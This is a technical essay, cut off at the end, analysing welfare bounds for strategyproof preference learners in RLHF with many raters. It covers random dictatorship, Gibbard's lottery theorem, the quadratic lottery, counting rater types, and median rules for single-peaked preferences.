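The ratio 1/k depends on each rater's favourite being worth about the same to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues put an upper limit B on the length of θ but no lower limit, so a dictator may care very little about the outcome. Multiplying rater 1's rewards in the dictator's table by 0.001 lowers the total for A to 0.001 and leaves the total for B at about 4, so the ratio drops from 0.2 to 0.00025. Smaller multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The learner can't correct for this, because rater 1's ranking hasn't changed and a truthful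 deterministic learner responds only to rankings.

Chakrabarty and Swamy describe the same problem for rules that use only rankings. If the true rewards can be any numbers that fit the rankings, no rule, truthful or not, has a meaningful welfare guarantee. Comparable scales therefore limit the loss to a factor of k rather than causing it. Without them, 1/k is still a correct upper bound on what a truthful learner can guarantee, but the actual guarantee is zero.

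Negative rewards can make the loss larger. The linear model allows them, and a rater may well regard some responses as harmful instead of merely useless. If raters 2 to 5 each value A at −1 instead of 0, the dictator's choice has a total reward of 1 − 4 = −3. The suboptimality doubles to about 1.6. The welfare ratio becomes −0.6, which can't be read as a share of the optimal welfare, so only the suboptimality is worth reporting in such cases.

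The suboptimality of (k − 1)/k also depends on the scale of the parameters, which have length √2 (about 1.41) in the construction. If the developer caps parameters at length 1, all rewards shrink in proportion, and the limiting suboptimality for five raters is about 0.57 instead of 0.8, but the ratio doesn't change.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call the corollary's bound on the ratio a direct consequence of the theorem's bound on suboptimality, but it also depends on the best achievable welfare. The ratio equals 1 − (suboptimality / best achievable welfare), so a suboptimality of 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.2 if the best average welfare is 1, and 0.6 if it is 2. The corollary is correct because the best welfare in the construction is close to 1, which the statement of the theorem doesn't mention.

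### Noisy labels

A real learner has to estimate θ from a finite number of random labels. Even a deterministic algorithm can therefore pick different actions for the same raters with the same parameters, because their labels vary from one sample to the next. The voting rule built around it then has a random winner, so a theorem about deterministic rules doesn't apply. As it stands, the proof covers only learners that receive the parameters directly or get enough labels to recover them exactly.

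Noise affects even the dictatorial learner. Suppose it has 1,000 of rater 1's comparisons between A and B, which are worth 1 and 0.99 to rater 1, and picks whichever wins more of them. An honest rater 1 again picks A in only 50.25% of comparisons, so the learner picks A about 56% of the time and B about 44%. Because everybody else wants B, this raises the expected total from 1 to about 2.7. But if rater 1 labels as though B were worthless, they choose A about 73% of the time, and the learner is practically certain to pick A. Rater 1 gains only about 0.004 by lying this way, but the dictatorial learner is no longer exactly strategyproof.

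No learner that responds to its raters' labels can be exactly strategyproof with a finite number of Bradley–Terry labels if raters may have any parameter up to the length limit. Raters with parameters θ and θ/1000 agree about which policies are better, but the second rater's honest labels are almost pure coin tosses. Honesty must be the best strategy for both, so these nearly random labels must serve the first rater as well as that rater's own honest labels do. Dividing θ by ever larger numbers shows that coin tosses must be as good for the first rater as honesty. The same applies to a rater with parameter −θ, who wants the exact opposite. If coin tosses are the best possible labels for both of them, no labels that either could produce can raise or lower the expected reward. Since this holds for every θ, the learner's policy can't depend, on average, on what any rater reports.

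When there are many actions, a learner that ignores its raters can't guarantee even 1/k of the best welfare, so the bound still holds, though for a less interesting reason. The theorem is more informative for a developer when labels are plentiful and the learner comes close to knowing each θ. Exact truthfulness is then at least a coherent goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own learner. Under their assumptions, it is exactly strategyproof when raters report their parameters directly, but when it learns from labels, they can prove only that the gain from lying is small and shrinks as the number of labels grows.

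For learners with random outputs, whether the randomness comes from the labels or from the learner itself, the proof relies on a later theorem by Gibbard about voting rules that use lotteries.

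## Checking whether the bound survives when the learner randomises

A learner can randomise either by choosing a deterministic policy at random once, during training, or by outputting a policy that chooses its actions at random. Raters in this model care only about expected reward, so only the probability of each action matters to them, however the learner randomises.

Randomising allows truthful rules that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem excludes for deterministic learners. The simplest is random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and picks that rater's favourite action. A rater's report matters only if they are drawn, and honesty then gets them their favourite, so nobody gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the 1/k bound also holds for randomised learners. They are right about the welfare ratio, but their proof has a gap. Closing it requires separate arguments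 for learners that use only rankings and learners that also use the strength of preferences.

### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

In 1977 Gibbard extended the earlier theorem to voting rules that return a lottery, meaning a probability of winning for each candidate. His result concerns ordinal rules, which use only the voters' rankings. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, state it, the truthful ordinal rules are exactly the probability mixtures of

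- truthful unilateral rules, under which the lottery depends on one fixed voter's ballot, and
- truthful duple rules, under which only two fixed candidates can ever win.

A mixture picks one of its component rules at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the ballots, and applies it. Random dictatorship mixes k unilateral rules with equal probability. A rule that draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

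Here, a rule is truthful only if an honest ballot maximises the voter's expected reward for every set of rewards that fits the voter's ranking. Equivalently, for every number t, no other ballot may give the voter a better chance of getting one of their top t candidates. Chakrabarty and Swamy propose a weaker condition, under which voters compare two lotteries by the chance of their favourite and consider their second choice only to break a tie. Far more rules meet this condition, including one that agrees with plurality voting (the candidate with the most first places wins) with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. But a rater who maximises expected reward would give up a little of their favourite's chance of winning for a much better chance of their second choice, so a learner that meets the weaker condition need not be strategyproof.

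A unilateral rule doesn't have to be a dictatorship. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give the example of a rule that elects each of one fixed voter's top two candidates with probability 1/2. The voter can't improve on an honest ballot, because any other pair would contain a candidate they like less.

### The published argument for randomised policies

Kleine Buening and colleagues again build a voting rule from the learner, setting each rater's rewards to nearly 1 for their first and second choices and nearly 0 for the rest. They cite Gibbard for the claim that a truthful rule must be a mixture of dictatorial rules and duple rules. Their construction has k raters, each with a favourite action of their own, and K other actions, any of which could serve as a compromise.

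1. A dictatorial rule picks some rater's private favourite, so it never picks a compromise.
2. A duple rule can pick at most two actions. With K possible compromises, there must be at least one, say b, that the duple rules in the mixture pick with a total probability of at most 2/K.
3. Let every rater rank b second. Its total reward is then nearly k, while any other action's total is at most about 1.
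4. The learner picks b with probability at most 2/K, so its welfare ratio is at most about 1/k + 2/K.

With k = 4 raters and K = 400 possible compromises, the ratio is at most about 0.255. We can make K as large as we like, and the bound approaches 1/k as K grows.

### A truthful learner that escapes the argument

Step 1 holds for dictatorial rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows every truthful unilateral rule, including ones that are not dictatorial. For example, a learner could draw a rater at random and then pick one of that rater's top two actions at random. This learner is truthful for the same reason as the fixed-voter version, and it picks the compromise half the time.

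In the four-rater example, where everyone values style S at 0.99, this top-two learner has an expected total of (3.96 + 1)/2 = 2.48. This is about 0.63 of the best total, 3.96, compared with 0.25 for random dictatorship. With k raters and a compromise worth almost 1, the ratio is (k + 1)/(2k), which stays above a half for any number of raters.

So establishing the bound for this learner requires a different population from the one in the published proof. In one that works, each of the four raters has two private actions worth about 1, and S comes third, worth only slightly less. The top-two learner then never picks S, and its ratio drops to about 0.25. A developer could have the learner draw from the top three instead, but with one more private action per rater, it would again never pick S.

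### The repair for rules that use only rankings

The same construction works against every ordinal rule at once. Each rater has q − 1 private actions and ranks the shared action S in place q. Each rater values their top q actions at nearly 1 and the rest at nearly 0. This takes k(q − 1) + 1 actions.

In proving a different bound, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use a short lemma that limits how often a truthful rule can pick S here. We assume for now that the rule is neutral, meaning that swapping the names of two actions on every report also swaps their probabilities. If a neutral, truthful, unilateral rule gave S a probability above 1/q, some action X that the rater prefers to S would have a lower probability than S, since the q probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The rater could then gain by exchanging X and S on their report, which would exchange those two probabilities and leave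 the others unchanged. This contradicts truthfulness, so S has a probability of at most 1/q.

The duple part of the mixture can't help much. A neutral mixture of duple rules in effect picks its two actions at random, so the pair includes S with probability 2/m, where m is the number of actions.

Assuming that the learner is neutral loses no generality. A developer can make any learner neutral by shuffling the names of the actions at random before running it and translating the answer back. The shuffled learner is still truthful, and its welfare on a population is the average of what the original learner achieves on renamed copies of that population, so its worst case can't be lower than the original's. Any upper bound on the welfare that neutral truthful learners can guarantee therefore applies to all truthful learners.

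With four raters and q = 100, there are 397 actions. A unilateral rule picks S at most 1% of the time, and the duple part picks it about 0.5% of the time. Every other action has a total of about 1, so the learner's expected total is at most about 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, whereas S would give about 4, a ratio of at most 0.26. As q grows, the ratio approaches 1/k and the suboptimality approaches (k − 1)/k, the figures that Kleine Buening and colleagues claim.

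The repair uses longer reward parameters than the original proof. A rater with a hundred rewards near 1 has a θ of length 10, compared with about 1.41 in the original construction. If the developer caps the length of θ at 1.41, all rewards shrink about sevenfold and the suboptimality falls from 0.74 to roughly 0.1, but the ratio stays the same.

### Truthful learners that use the strength of preferences

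A deterministic truthful learner responds only to rankings, so the proof for definite answers lost nothing by turning rewards into ballots. With lotteries this is no longer true. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen discuss a rule called the quadratic lottery, due to Feige and Tennenholtz, that is truthful and cardinal. It is a rule for three actions. It draws a rater and rescales their reported rewards so that the best action is worth 1 and the worst 0. If the middle action is then worth α, the rule picks

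- the best action with probability (4 − α²)/6,
- the middle action with probability (1 + 2α)/6,
- the worst action with probability (1 − α)²/6.

A rater who values the middle action at 0.9 gets it 47% of the time, and one who values it at 0.1 gets it 20% of the time. To see that honesty is best, suppose the true value is α and the rater reports β. The expected reward is

$$\frac{(4-\beta^2) + \alpha(1+2\beta)}{6},$$

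which is largest at β = α. Reporting a false order doesn't help either, because the rule never gives a lower-ranked action a higher probability.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem does not apply to cardinal rules, and converting them into voting rules does not make it apply. For example, a learner might use only rater 1's θ to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. It picks the option with the higher expected reward under that θ, so it is truthful. The conversion turns the ranking A, B, C into rewards of 1, 1 − δ and 0, and the learner picks B. But a voter with that ranking might value B at only 0.1. This voter does better by submitting A, C, B, which produces the coin toss and an expected reward of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The voting rule is therefore not truthful, at least in the sense that Gibbard's theorem requires.

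Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a later paper, Gibbard's "Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes" (1978), but its theorem doesn't cover a cardinal learner that accepts any θ. According to Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, the theorem covers only indirect mechanisms with finitely many strategies, where each participant picks from a finite list of moves instead of stating their preferences, and the proof depends on that list being finite. A learner that accepts any θ allows infinitely many possible reports.

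### Truthful learners as menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a description of all truthful rules, ordinal or cardinal, from older work on social choice. A learner is strategyproof if and only if it acts as though it gave each rater a menu of outcomes that depends only on the other raters' reports, then always delivered that rater's favourite item. For a randomised learner, each item on the menu is a lottery over actions.

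A rater's menu is everything they could bring about by changing their report. If the learner is truthful, an honest report must get the rater their favourite item on the menu, or they would gain by lying. Conversely, if an honest report always gets the rater their favourite item from a menu they can't change, no lie can get them anything better.

| Learner | A rater's menu |
|---|---|
| Fixed dictatorship, for the dictator | Every action |
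| Fixed dictatorship, for anyone else | One item, the dictator's favourite |
| Random dictatorship | Any action with probability 1/k, and otherwise a favourite of some other rater |
| Top-two learner | Any pair of actions with probability 1/2k each, and otherwise one of another rater's top two |

A learner that maximises average reported reward fails this test. In the summary-style example, rater 1 can get style A by exaggerating, so A is on rater 1's menu. But when rater 1 reports honestly, the learner chooses the compromise S, which rater 1 likes slightly less.

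The menu description makes it easy to check a proposed learner, but finding a good one is hard because a single outcome has to be every rater's favourite on their own menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody has an explicit list of the truthful rules for people who maximise expected reward, even for lotteries over a handful of alternatives. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe the same problem as open. Without such a list, a proof that covers cardinal learners can't go through the possible rules one by one, which is how the proof for ordinal rules works.

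### The information that a truthful learner has to ignore

The menu description implies that no truthful learner can give a rater a better result for caring more about everything. If a rater's θ is multiplied by ten, every item on their menu is worth ten times as much to them, but their favourite item stays the same. A truthful learner can still use the fact that a rater prefers A to B much more than B to C.

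Total welfare depends on how much each rater has at stake. If one rater has a great deal at stake and the others have hardly anything, the best action is the one that rater prefers. A learner can identify that rater from Bradley–Terry labels, but a strategyproof learner can't act on this information.

Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015), in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?*, use this observation to derive a bound for every truthful lottery rule. In an example with four raters and four actions, each rater gets a reward of 0.001 from their own action and nothing from the other three actions.

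1. The four probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one rater's action has a probability of at most 1/4. Suppose it is rater 3's.
2. Now raise rater 3's reward for that action to 1 and leave everyone else's alone. If the learner responded by making the action more likely, a rater 3 with a true reward of 0.001 would gain by reporting 1. So the probability stays at or below 1/4.
3. The best total is now 1, and the learner's expected total is at most about 0.251.

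Shrinking the other raters' rewards further brings the ratio as close to 1/4 as we like. The same reasoning gives 1/k for k raters. Fotakis and colleagues instead let the one large stake grow without limit. Shrinking the other stakes has the same effect and also works when the developer caps the length of θ. The raters here are indifferent between the actions they don't want, but the argument doesn't require this. If those actions have tiny rewards that differ slightly, the probability in step 2 can rise only by a tiny amount.

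This argument depends only on the probability with which the learner takes each action and doesn't use Gibbard's theorems, so it holds whether the randomness comes from a deliberate lottery or from a finite sample of noisy labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues' corollary that the welfare ratio is at most 1/k therefore applies to every strategyproof learner, provided that there are at least as many actions as raters and that some raters may care much less than others.

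The repair supports the main theorem, which concerns suboptimality, less strongly. Welfare is an average over raters, so the best achievable welfare in this population is only 1/k, and the learner achieves about 1/k². The suboptimality is therefore about (k − 1)/k², or 0.19 for four raters, whereas the theorem gives 0.75. If rewards can be as high as B instead of 1, the suboptimality grows to B(k − 1)/k², which reaches the theorem's figure once B is at least k. For rewards that never exceed 1, neither the repair nor the scale argument proves the theorem's figure for every cardinal learner.

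### What random dictatorship guarantees

Random dictatorship reaches the ratio of 1/k whenever rewards are non-negative. Write $u_i(a)$ for rater i's reward from action a, $f_i$ for rater i's favourite action and $a^*$ for the action with the highest total. When the lot falls on rater i, the total is at least $u_i(f_i)$, because nobody's reward is negative, and $u_i(f_i)$ is at least $u_i(a^*)$. The expected total is therefore at least

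$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i(f_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i(a^*),$$

and the right-hand side is 1/k of the best total.

The lottery improves on a fixed dictator, whose guarantee is zero when reward scales differ, because it gives the rater with the most at stake at least a 1/k chance of deciding.

A learner that ignores all labels and picks one of the m actions at random guarantees a ratio of 1/m, since it picks the best action with that probability. This is the better guarantee when there are fewer actions than raters. In that case, as Fotakis and colleagues observe, no truthful learner can guarantee more, because the scale argument gives a ceiling of 1/m when m raters each want a different action and the remaining raters are nearly indifferent. Chakrabarty and Swamy write that no rule has a non-trivial guarantee if reward scales are unknown, so they presumably count 1/m as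 trivial.

Negative rewards break the ratio guarantee for random dictatorship, as they do for a fixed dictator. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a rater who does worse than under a random choice has negative welfare, so random dictatorship can be unboundedly bad.

Suboptimality doesn't depend on where zero lies on each rater's reward scale, so we can shift each scale until that rater's worst action has reward 0. If no rater's best and worst actions differ by more than 1 in reward, the best average reward is then at most 1. Random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of that best average, so its suboptimality is at most (k − 1)/k, even if some of the original rewards were negative.

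A developer may not want to hand a whole system to one randomly drawn contractor, as random dictatorship does. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their linear model, where a system repeatedly chooses between two options, a single set of model parameters can give every rater the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as desired. That system randomises its individual choices, so the raters' welfare doesn't depend on which contractor is drawn.

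### When every rater has the same scale

The scale argument needs one rater who cares far more than the others. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen exclude such a rater by normalising rewards, so that each rater's best action is worth 1 and their worst 0. A randomised learner can then do much better, and the welfare it can guarantee depends on the number of actions.

For three actions and a large number of raters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen obtain these guarantees.

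| Rule for three actions | Guaranteed welfare ratio |
|---|---|
| Random action | 1/3 |
| Random dictatorship | About 1/2 |
| Best ordinal rule | Between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Quadratic lottery mixed with random dictatorship | Above 0.660 |

The last rule does better than every ordinal rule, so even a truthful learner can gain from using the strength of preferences. The gap between randomised and deterministic learners is much larger. With a thousand raters and three actions, a deterministic truthful learner can guarantee only 0.001 of the best welfare. A developer who has to choose one of three house styles and insists on exact truthfulness therefore has a strong reason to use a lottery.

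The advantage shrinks as the number of actions grows. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a guarantee of 0.37/m^(3/4) for a rule that picks one of the m actions at random with probability 3/4, and otherwise draws a rater at random and picks at random from that rater's top √m actions. If many raters have the best action in their top √m, the second step picks it often enough. If few do, then either the best total isn't very high or raters like many actions, and a random action does reasonably well in both cases. For 10,000 actions, the guarantee is 0.00037, compared with 0.0001 for a purely random action.

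The 2019 revision of Lee's (2013) *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* improves the guarantee from one proportional to 1/m^(3/4) to one proportional to 1/m^(2/3). Lee's rule uses a coin toss to choose between random dictatorship and a random pick from a random rater's top m^(1/3) actions.

No ordinal rule can beat this by more than a constant factor. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove it with a population built around one compromise action. With 1,000 actions, 999 raters each want a different action and rank the compromise last. Another hundred raters each have ten actions of their own that they value at nearly 1, and they rank the compromise eleventh, valuing it only slightly less. The compromise has a total value of about 100, and every other action has at most about 2. A truthful rule selects the compromise less than 1% of the time, because it must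 draw one of the hundred raters and then pick that rater's eleventh choice. Its ratio on this population is therefore about 0.03 at best. The same upper bound also applies to cardinal rules that consult a single randomly drawn rater, such as the quadratic lottery.

The ceiling doesn't extend to cardinal rules that combine several raters' reports, although Lee concludes that the problem is solved. Lee relies at one point on a lemma that every truthful rule is ordinal, but the lemma is missing from the paper and the quadratic lottery is a counterexample. For truthful rules in general, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen could prove only that none guarantees 0.94 of the best welfare. The gap between 0.94 and a ceiling that shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows shows how little is known about truthful cardinal rules.

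For language models, the results that depend on m are of little help, because the number of possible responses is enormous. With a thousand raters and a million responses, 1/m^(2/3) is 0.0001, which is less than the 0.001 that random dictatorship guarantees. The repaired proof shows that, for a given number of raters and enough actions, no ordinal learner guarantees noticeably more than 1/k, even when all raters share the same scale.

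The table below collects the best welfare ratio that a truthful learner can guarantee, for at least two raters and at least three actions.

| | Every rater's rewards run from 0 to 1 | Non-negative rewards on any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Exactly 1/k, which a fixed dictator achieves | Zero |
| Random, using only rankings | At least 1/k, and no more than that in the limit of many actions. For m actions and many raters, proportional to 1/m^(2/3) | Exactly 1/k or 1/m, whichever is larger |
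| Random, also using strength of preference | Unknown. At least as good as with rankings alone, and below 0.94. Above 0.660 for three actions | Exactly 1/k or 1/m, whichever is larger |

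## Counting rater types instead of raters

If a developer has four raters and hires 996 more, the worst-case welfare ratio in the theorem falls from 1/4 to 1/1,000. But suppose every new rater has the same preferences as one of the original four, and the four types end up equally common. Every policy then has the same average reward as before, and the worst case on such a population is still 1/4. Proving this is harder than it may seem, because we have to show that the 250 raters of one type act like a single rater even though they can lie together in ways that one person can't.

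### Why identical raters can't gain by lying together

Strategyproofness prevents a rater from gaining by lying alone. It also prevents raters who share a reward function from gaining by lying together. If three such raters all lie, perhaps in different ways, they can switch to honest reports one by one. No switch leaves the rater who makes it worse off, so none leaves the other two worse off, because all three have the same reward function.

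1. Rater 1 becomes honest while raters 2 and 3 still lie. Honesty is best for rater 1 whatever the others report, so rater 1's expected reward rises or stays the same.
2. Rater 2 becomes honest while rater 3 still lies. Rater 2's expected reward can't fall, for the same reason.
3. Rater 3 becomes honest, and again the expected reward can't fall.

Because the three raters have the same reward function, a step that doesn't hurt one of them doesn't hurt the others. All three therefore do at least as well when they are all honest as when they all lie. The argument works for a block of any size and for learners that randomise. It requires honesty to be best even when others lie, since raters 2 and 3 are still lying in step 1.

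Lu, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games*, proved this lemma for rules that use people's reported addresses to choose where to build public facilities. They named the property partial group strategyproofness. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, credit them with the lemma but also cite a 1980 paper by Hervé Moulin, so the idea may predate the 2010 paper.

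The lemma doesn't cover raters of different types. Under random dictatorship, each rater in the four-rater summary example expects a reward of 0.25. If all four agree to name the compromise style S as their favourite, each gets 0.99. The pact is unstable because a rater who instead names their own favourite expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.9925.

### From k raters to T types

Suppose k raters fall into T types of equal size. We can turn any truthful learner for k raters into a learner for T raters that copies each reported parameter k/T times and runs the original learner on the copies. If one of the T raters could gain by lying, a block of k/T identical raters could gain by telling the same lie together, which contradicts the lemma. The new learner is therefore truthful, and the earlier theorems apply to it with T in place of k. The average over T equal blocks equals the average over T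 raters, so the welfare figures carry over too. Under the same conditions on actions and reward scales as before, no truthful learner can guarantee more than 1/T of the best welfare on populations with T types of equal size.

Random dictatorship reaches 1/T whenever rewards are non-negative, by the same argument that gave 1/k for k raters.

If 1,000 raters are split evenly among four types, whose favourites are styles A, B, C and D, choosing one type's favourite gives a total reward of 250, while choosing S gives 990. The loss factor is 3.96, and it approaches 4 as the value of S to each rater approaches 1. The factor of 1,000 is still correct as a worst case over all populations of 1,000 raters, because in some of them every rater has a different favourite. A developer with good evidence that there are four types of equal size can ignore those populations.

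Headcount may still matter when labels are scarce. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median-based learner and bound its suboptimality when all k raters share a reward function. With the same number of labels per rater, this bound is k times the bound for a single rater. It is only an upper limit on the loss, and it shrinks as each rater supplies more labels.

### Types of different sizes

When types differ in size, the number of types no longer determines the loss. The population on which a fixed dictator fails contains only two types, the dictator and everyone else, but with 1,000 raters the ratio is 1/1,000 instead of 1/2. Lu and colleagues found a similar result for deterministic truthful rules that place two facilities on a line. With n people at only three addresses, one person at the first and the rest split equally between the other two, the worst-case loss factor is at least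 (n − 1)/2.

Random dictatorship works better with unequal types because it chooses each type with probability proportional to its size. Suppose three types make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the raters. Each type's favourite is worth 1 to its own members and nothing to anyone else, and all three types share a second choice worth almost 1.

| Type | Chance of being drawn | Average reward if drawn | Product |
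|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.38 |

The shared second choice would give an average of almost 1, so the welfare ratio is about 0.38 and the loss factor is about 2.6. Three equal types would give a loss factor of 3.

In general, write $p_t$ for the share of raters who belong to type t. With normalised rewards, random dictatorship guarantees a ratio of at least the sum of the squared shares, because the drawn type gets 1 and nobody gets less than 0. The inverse of this sum is the effective number of types,

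$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2}.$$

The effective number of types equals the actual number, T, when all types are equally large. If 990 raters agree and ten others each want something different, there are eleven types but the effective number is 1.02. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament when a few hold most of the seats.

Some truthful learners can do better than random dictatorship on a given set of shares. If the developer knew before reading any reports that rater 1 belonged to type X, making rater 1 the dictator would guarantee half of the best welfare, a loss factor of 2. If the developer instead inferred rater 1's type from the reports, raters could lie to influence who becomes the dictator.

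### A small type with a lot at stake

Calculating the loss from the effective number of types assumes that everyone has about the same amount at stake. Suppose type Z is people who use screen readers, and a summary's layout matters ten times as much to them. Their favourite is now worth 10 to them, and the shared second choice almost 10. Random dictatorship gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.74, while the second choice would give about 0.5 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.8. The loss factor rises from 2.6 to 3.8, which is more than the actual number of types, three.

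As type Z's stakes grow, the ratio approaches 0.2, which is type Z's share of the raters, and the loss factor approaches 5. If type Z had one member among 1,000 raters, the loss factor would approach 1,000. Without a limit on stakes, random dictatorship guarantees only a ratio equal to the smallest type's share of the raters.

A truthful learner can't respond to reported stakes, but the developer can set the weights in advance using facts that raters can't fake. If the developer can verify which of the three types each rater belongs to, including who uses a screen reader, the learner can choose each type with probability 1/3 and then follow a random rater of that type. This guarantees at least a third of the best welfare however the stakes differ, as long as rewards are non-negative.

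### How many types real rater pools contain

A developer can estimate the shares by fitting a reward parameter to each rater and clustering the results. They can also fit a mixture model, which assumes that each report comes from one of several reward functions and estimates the functions and the groups together. Recent studies mostly find one to four groups, but the number depends heavily on the method.

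*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts 348 people who labelled English texts for sexism into clusters of 75, 224 and 49, which marked on average 22, 44 and 64 per cent of texts as sexist. The number of clusters was chosen using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next one. The cluster sizes imply an effective number of 2.1 types. For a different set of annotators, the paper rejects a two-cluster solution because it would group people who flagged 7 per cent of texts with people who flagged 89 per cent. These clusters describe labelling habits, and two people with different thresholds for "sexist" might still want the same policy.

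Studies of people's tastes find similar numbers of groups. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026) settles on four groups for 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and notes that adding groups always improves the fit but may only capture noise. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) doesn't fix the number of groups beforehand, and finds two among people who rated films. On the same data, a standard mixture model left the number unclear even though its two-group version predicted held-out preferences about as well, so good predictions are weak evidence for any particular count.

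Pairwise comparisons make the problem harder. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the raters rank them A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. In both populations, half the raters prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone puts A and B above C and D. No set of separate pairwise comparisons, or even of three-way rankings, can distinguish the two populations.

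Building on earlier work, Li and colleagues state that a mixture of T ranking models can't be identified from rankings of fewer than 2T responses. In their experiment with artificial data, assigning reports to three or four groups from pairwise comparisons was no more accurate than guessing. The sushi study also used only pairwise counts summed over all respondents, so other sets of groups might fit its data equally well.

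Recording who gave each label would help, because a developer who can link a rater's answers can check whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Li and colleagues instead assign each ranking to a group separately.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, did use raters' identities. They gave each rater a reward function with a shared part and a personal part, then tested whether the personal part helped predict new comparisons. They used PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, another large dataset built to record disagreement. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions on either dataset. On Community Alignment, it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the raters they studied had supplied a median of 225 comparisons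 each.

The method can find types when they are distinct enough. Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite preferences in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54 to about 83 per cent. So these datasets probably don't contain two sharply opposed types, though they may well contain weaker differences. The fitted rewards predicted only about 67 per cent of new comparisons on Community Alignment, and the errors could come from noise, undetected disagreement or both.

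The choice of responses and raters may also hide types. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that the responses in PRISM are so alike that it is hard to learn people's values from them with standard methods. Two raters with opposite values will look identical if they never see a pair of responses on which they would choose differently. In Community Alignment, 66 per cent of the comparisons are not in English, but Eldagla and colleagues analysed only the English ones, so they may have missed types that differ by culture.

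### How a count of types can mislead

Real raters are seldom identical, and small differences weaken the block lemma. Suppose that any two raters in a block differ by at most 0.001 in the reward they get from any policy. When one of them switches from a lie to the truth, another member's reward can fall by up to 0.002. In a block of 250, switches by the other 249 members could together lower a member's reward by 0.498. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the lemma then gives little protection against joint lies, although the real gains from lying may be much smaller.

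Raters who are nearly the same can also be safely merged into one type when predicting welfare, and counting every slightly different parameter separately is misleading. If no policy's reward differs by more than 0.01 between any two raters, a learner that follows any one of them loses at most 0.02 in average reward, even if all 1,000 parameters are different.

Types that disagree only on rare prompts are easy to miss. If two types agree on 99 per cent of prompts, a rater who labels 20 random comparisons has an 18 per cent chance of seeing one where the types disagree. Missing the difference usually matters little, because even if the learner loses half the achievable reward on the rare prompts, the overall ratio is still 0.995. But if those prompts concern medical emergencies and each has a hundred times as much at stake, the ratio falls to about 0.75.

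Clusters may also reflect something other than preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often share an employer, a region and working conditions, which could make their answers similar. Nobody has directly measured how strong this correlation is among RLHF raters.

In some studies, the number of types is an assumption. Li and colleagues choose the number of groups before fitting their model. *MixDPO* (2026) treats Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements as relatively homogeneous because it has no labels for subgroups. That may be reasonable for a comparison, but missing labels are not evidence that the raters agree.

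An assumed number of types becomes a bigger problem when the learner uses it. Suppose a developer expects types X, Y and Z, groups raters by their reported favourite and gives each group an equal chance of deciding. Raters of every type value their own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.9 and the other types' favourites at 0. An honest member of X has an expected value of 1/3. If one member of X reports the second choice as their favourite while the others stay honest, there are four groups, and that rater's expected value rises to (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, so the learner is not strategyproof. Ordinary random dictatorship avoids this problem by giving each rater an equal chance instead of each group, so the developer needs the number of types only to predict the loss.

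## Checking whether a median rule is available

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's conclusion that a truthful deterministic learner must have a dictator depends on raters being able to hold any ranking of the actions. If their preferences are more limited, a learner may be able to use every rater's report and still be truthful. The best-known case is a choice along a line, such as the length of a summary, where the learner can pick the median of the lengths raters ask for.

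### Five raters and one number

Suppose five raters' ideal lengths for a summary are 100, 150, 200, 400 and 600 words, and each rater likes a summary less the further its length is from their ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked and call the ideal the rater's peak. The preferences needn't be symmetric, so the rater who wants 400 words may prefer 600 to 390.

Few rankings are single-peaked when there are many options. If the options are 100, 200 and 300 words, a single-peaked ranking cannot put 200 last, which leaves four of the six possible rankings. With five options, 16 of 120 remain.

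The median of the five ideals is 200. The rater who wants 400 words would like a longer summary, but has no useful lie.

- If this rater asks for 1,000 words, two reports are still below 200 and two above, so the median stays at 200.
- If this rater asks for 50 words, the reports become 50, 100, 150, 200 and 600, and the median falls to 150, which is further from 400.

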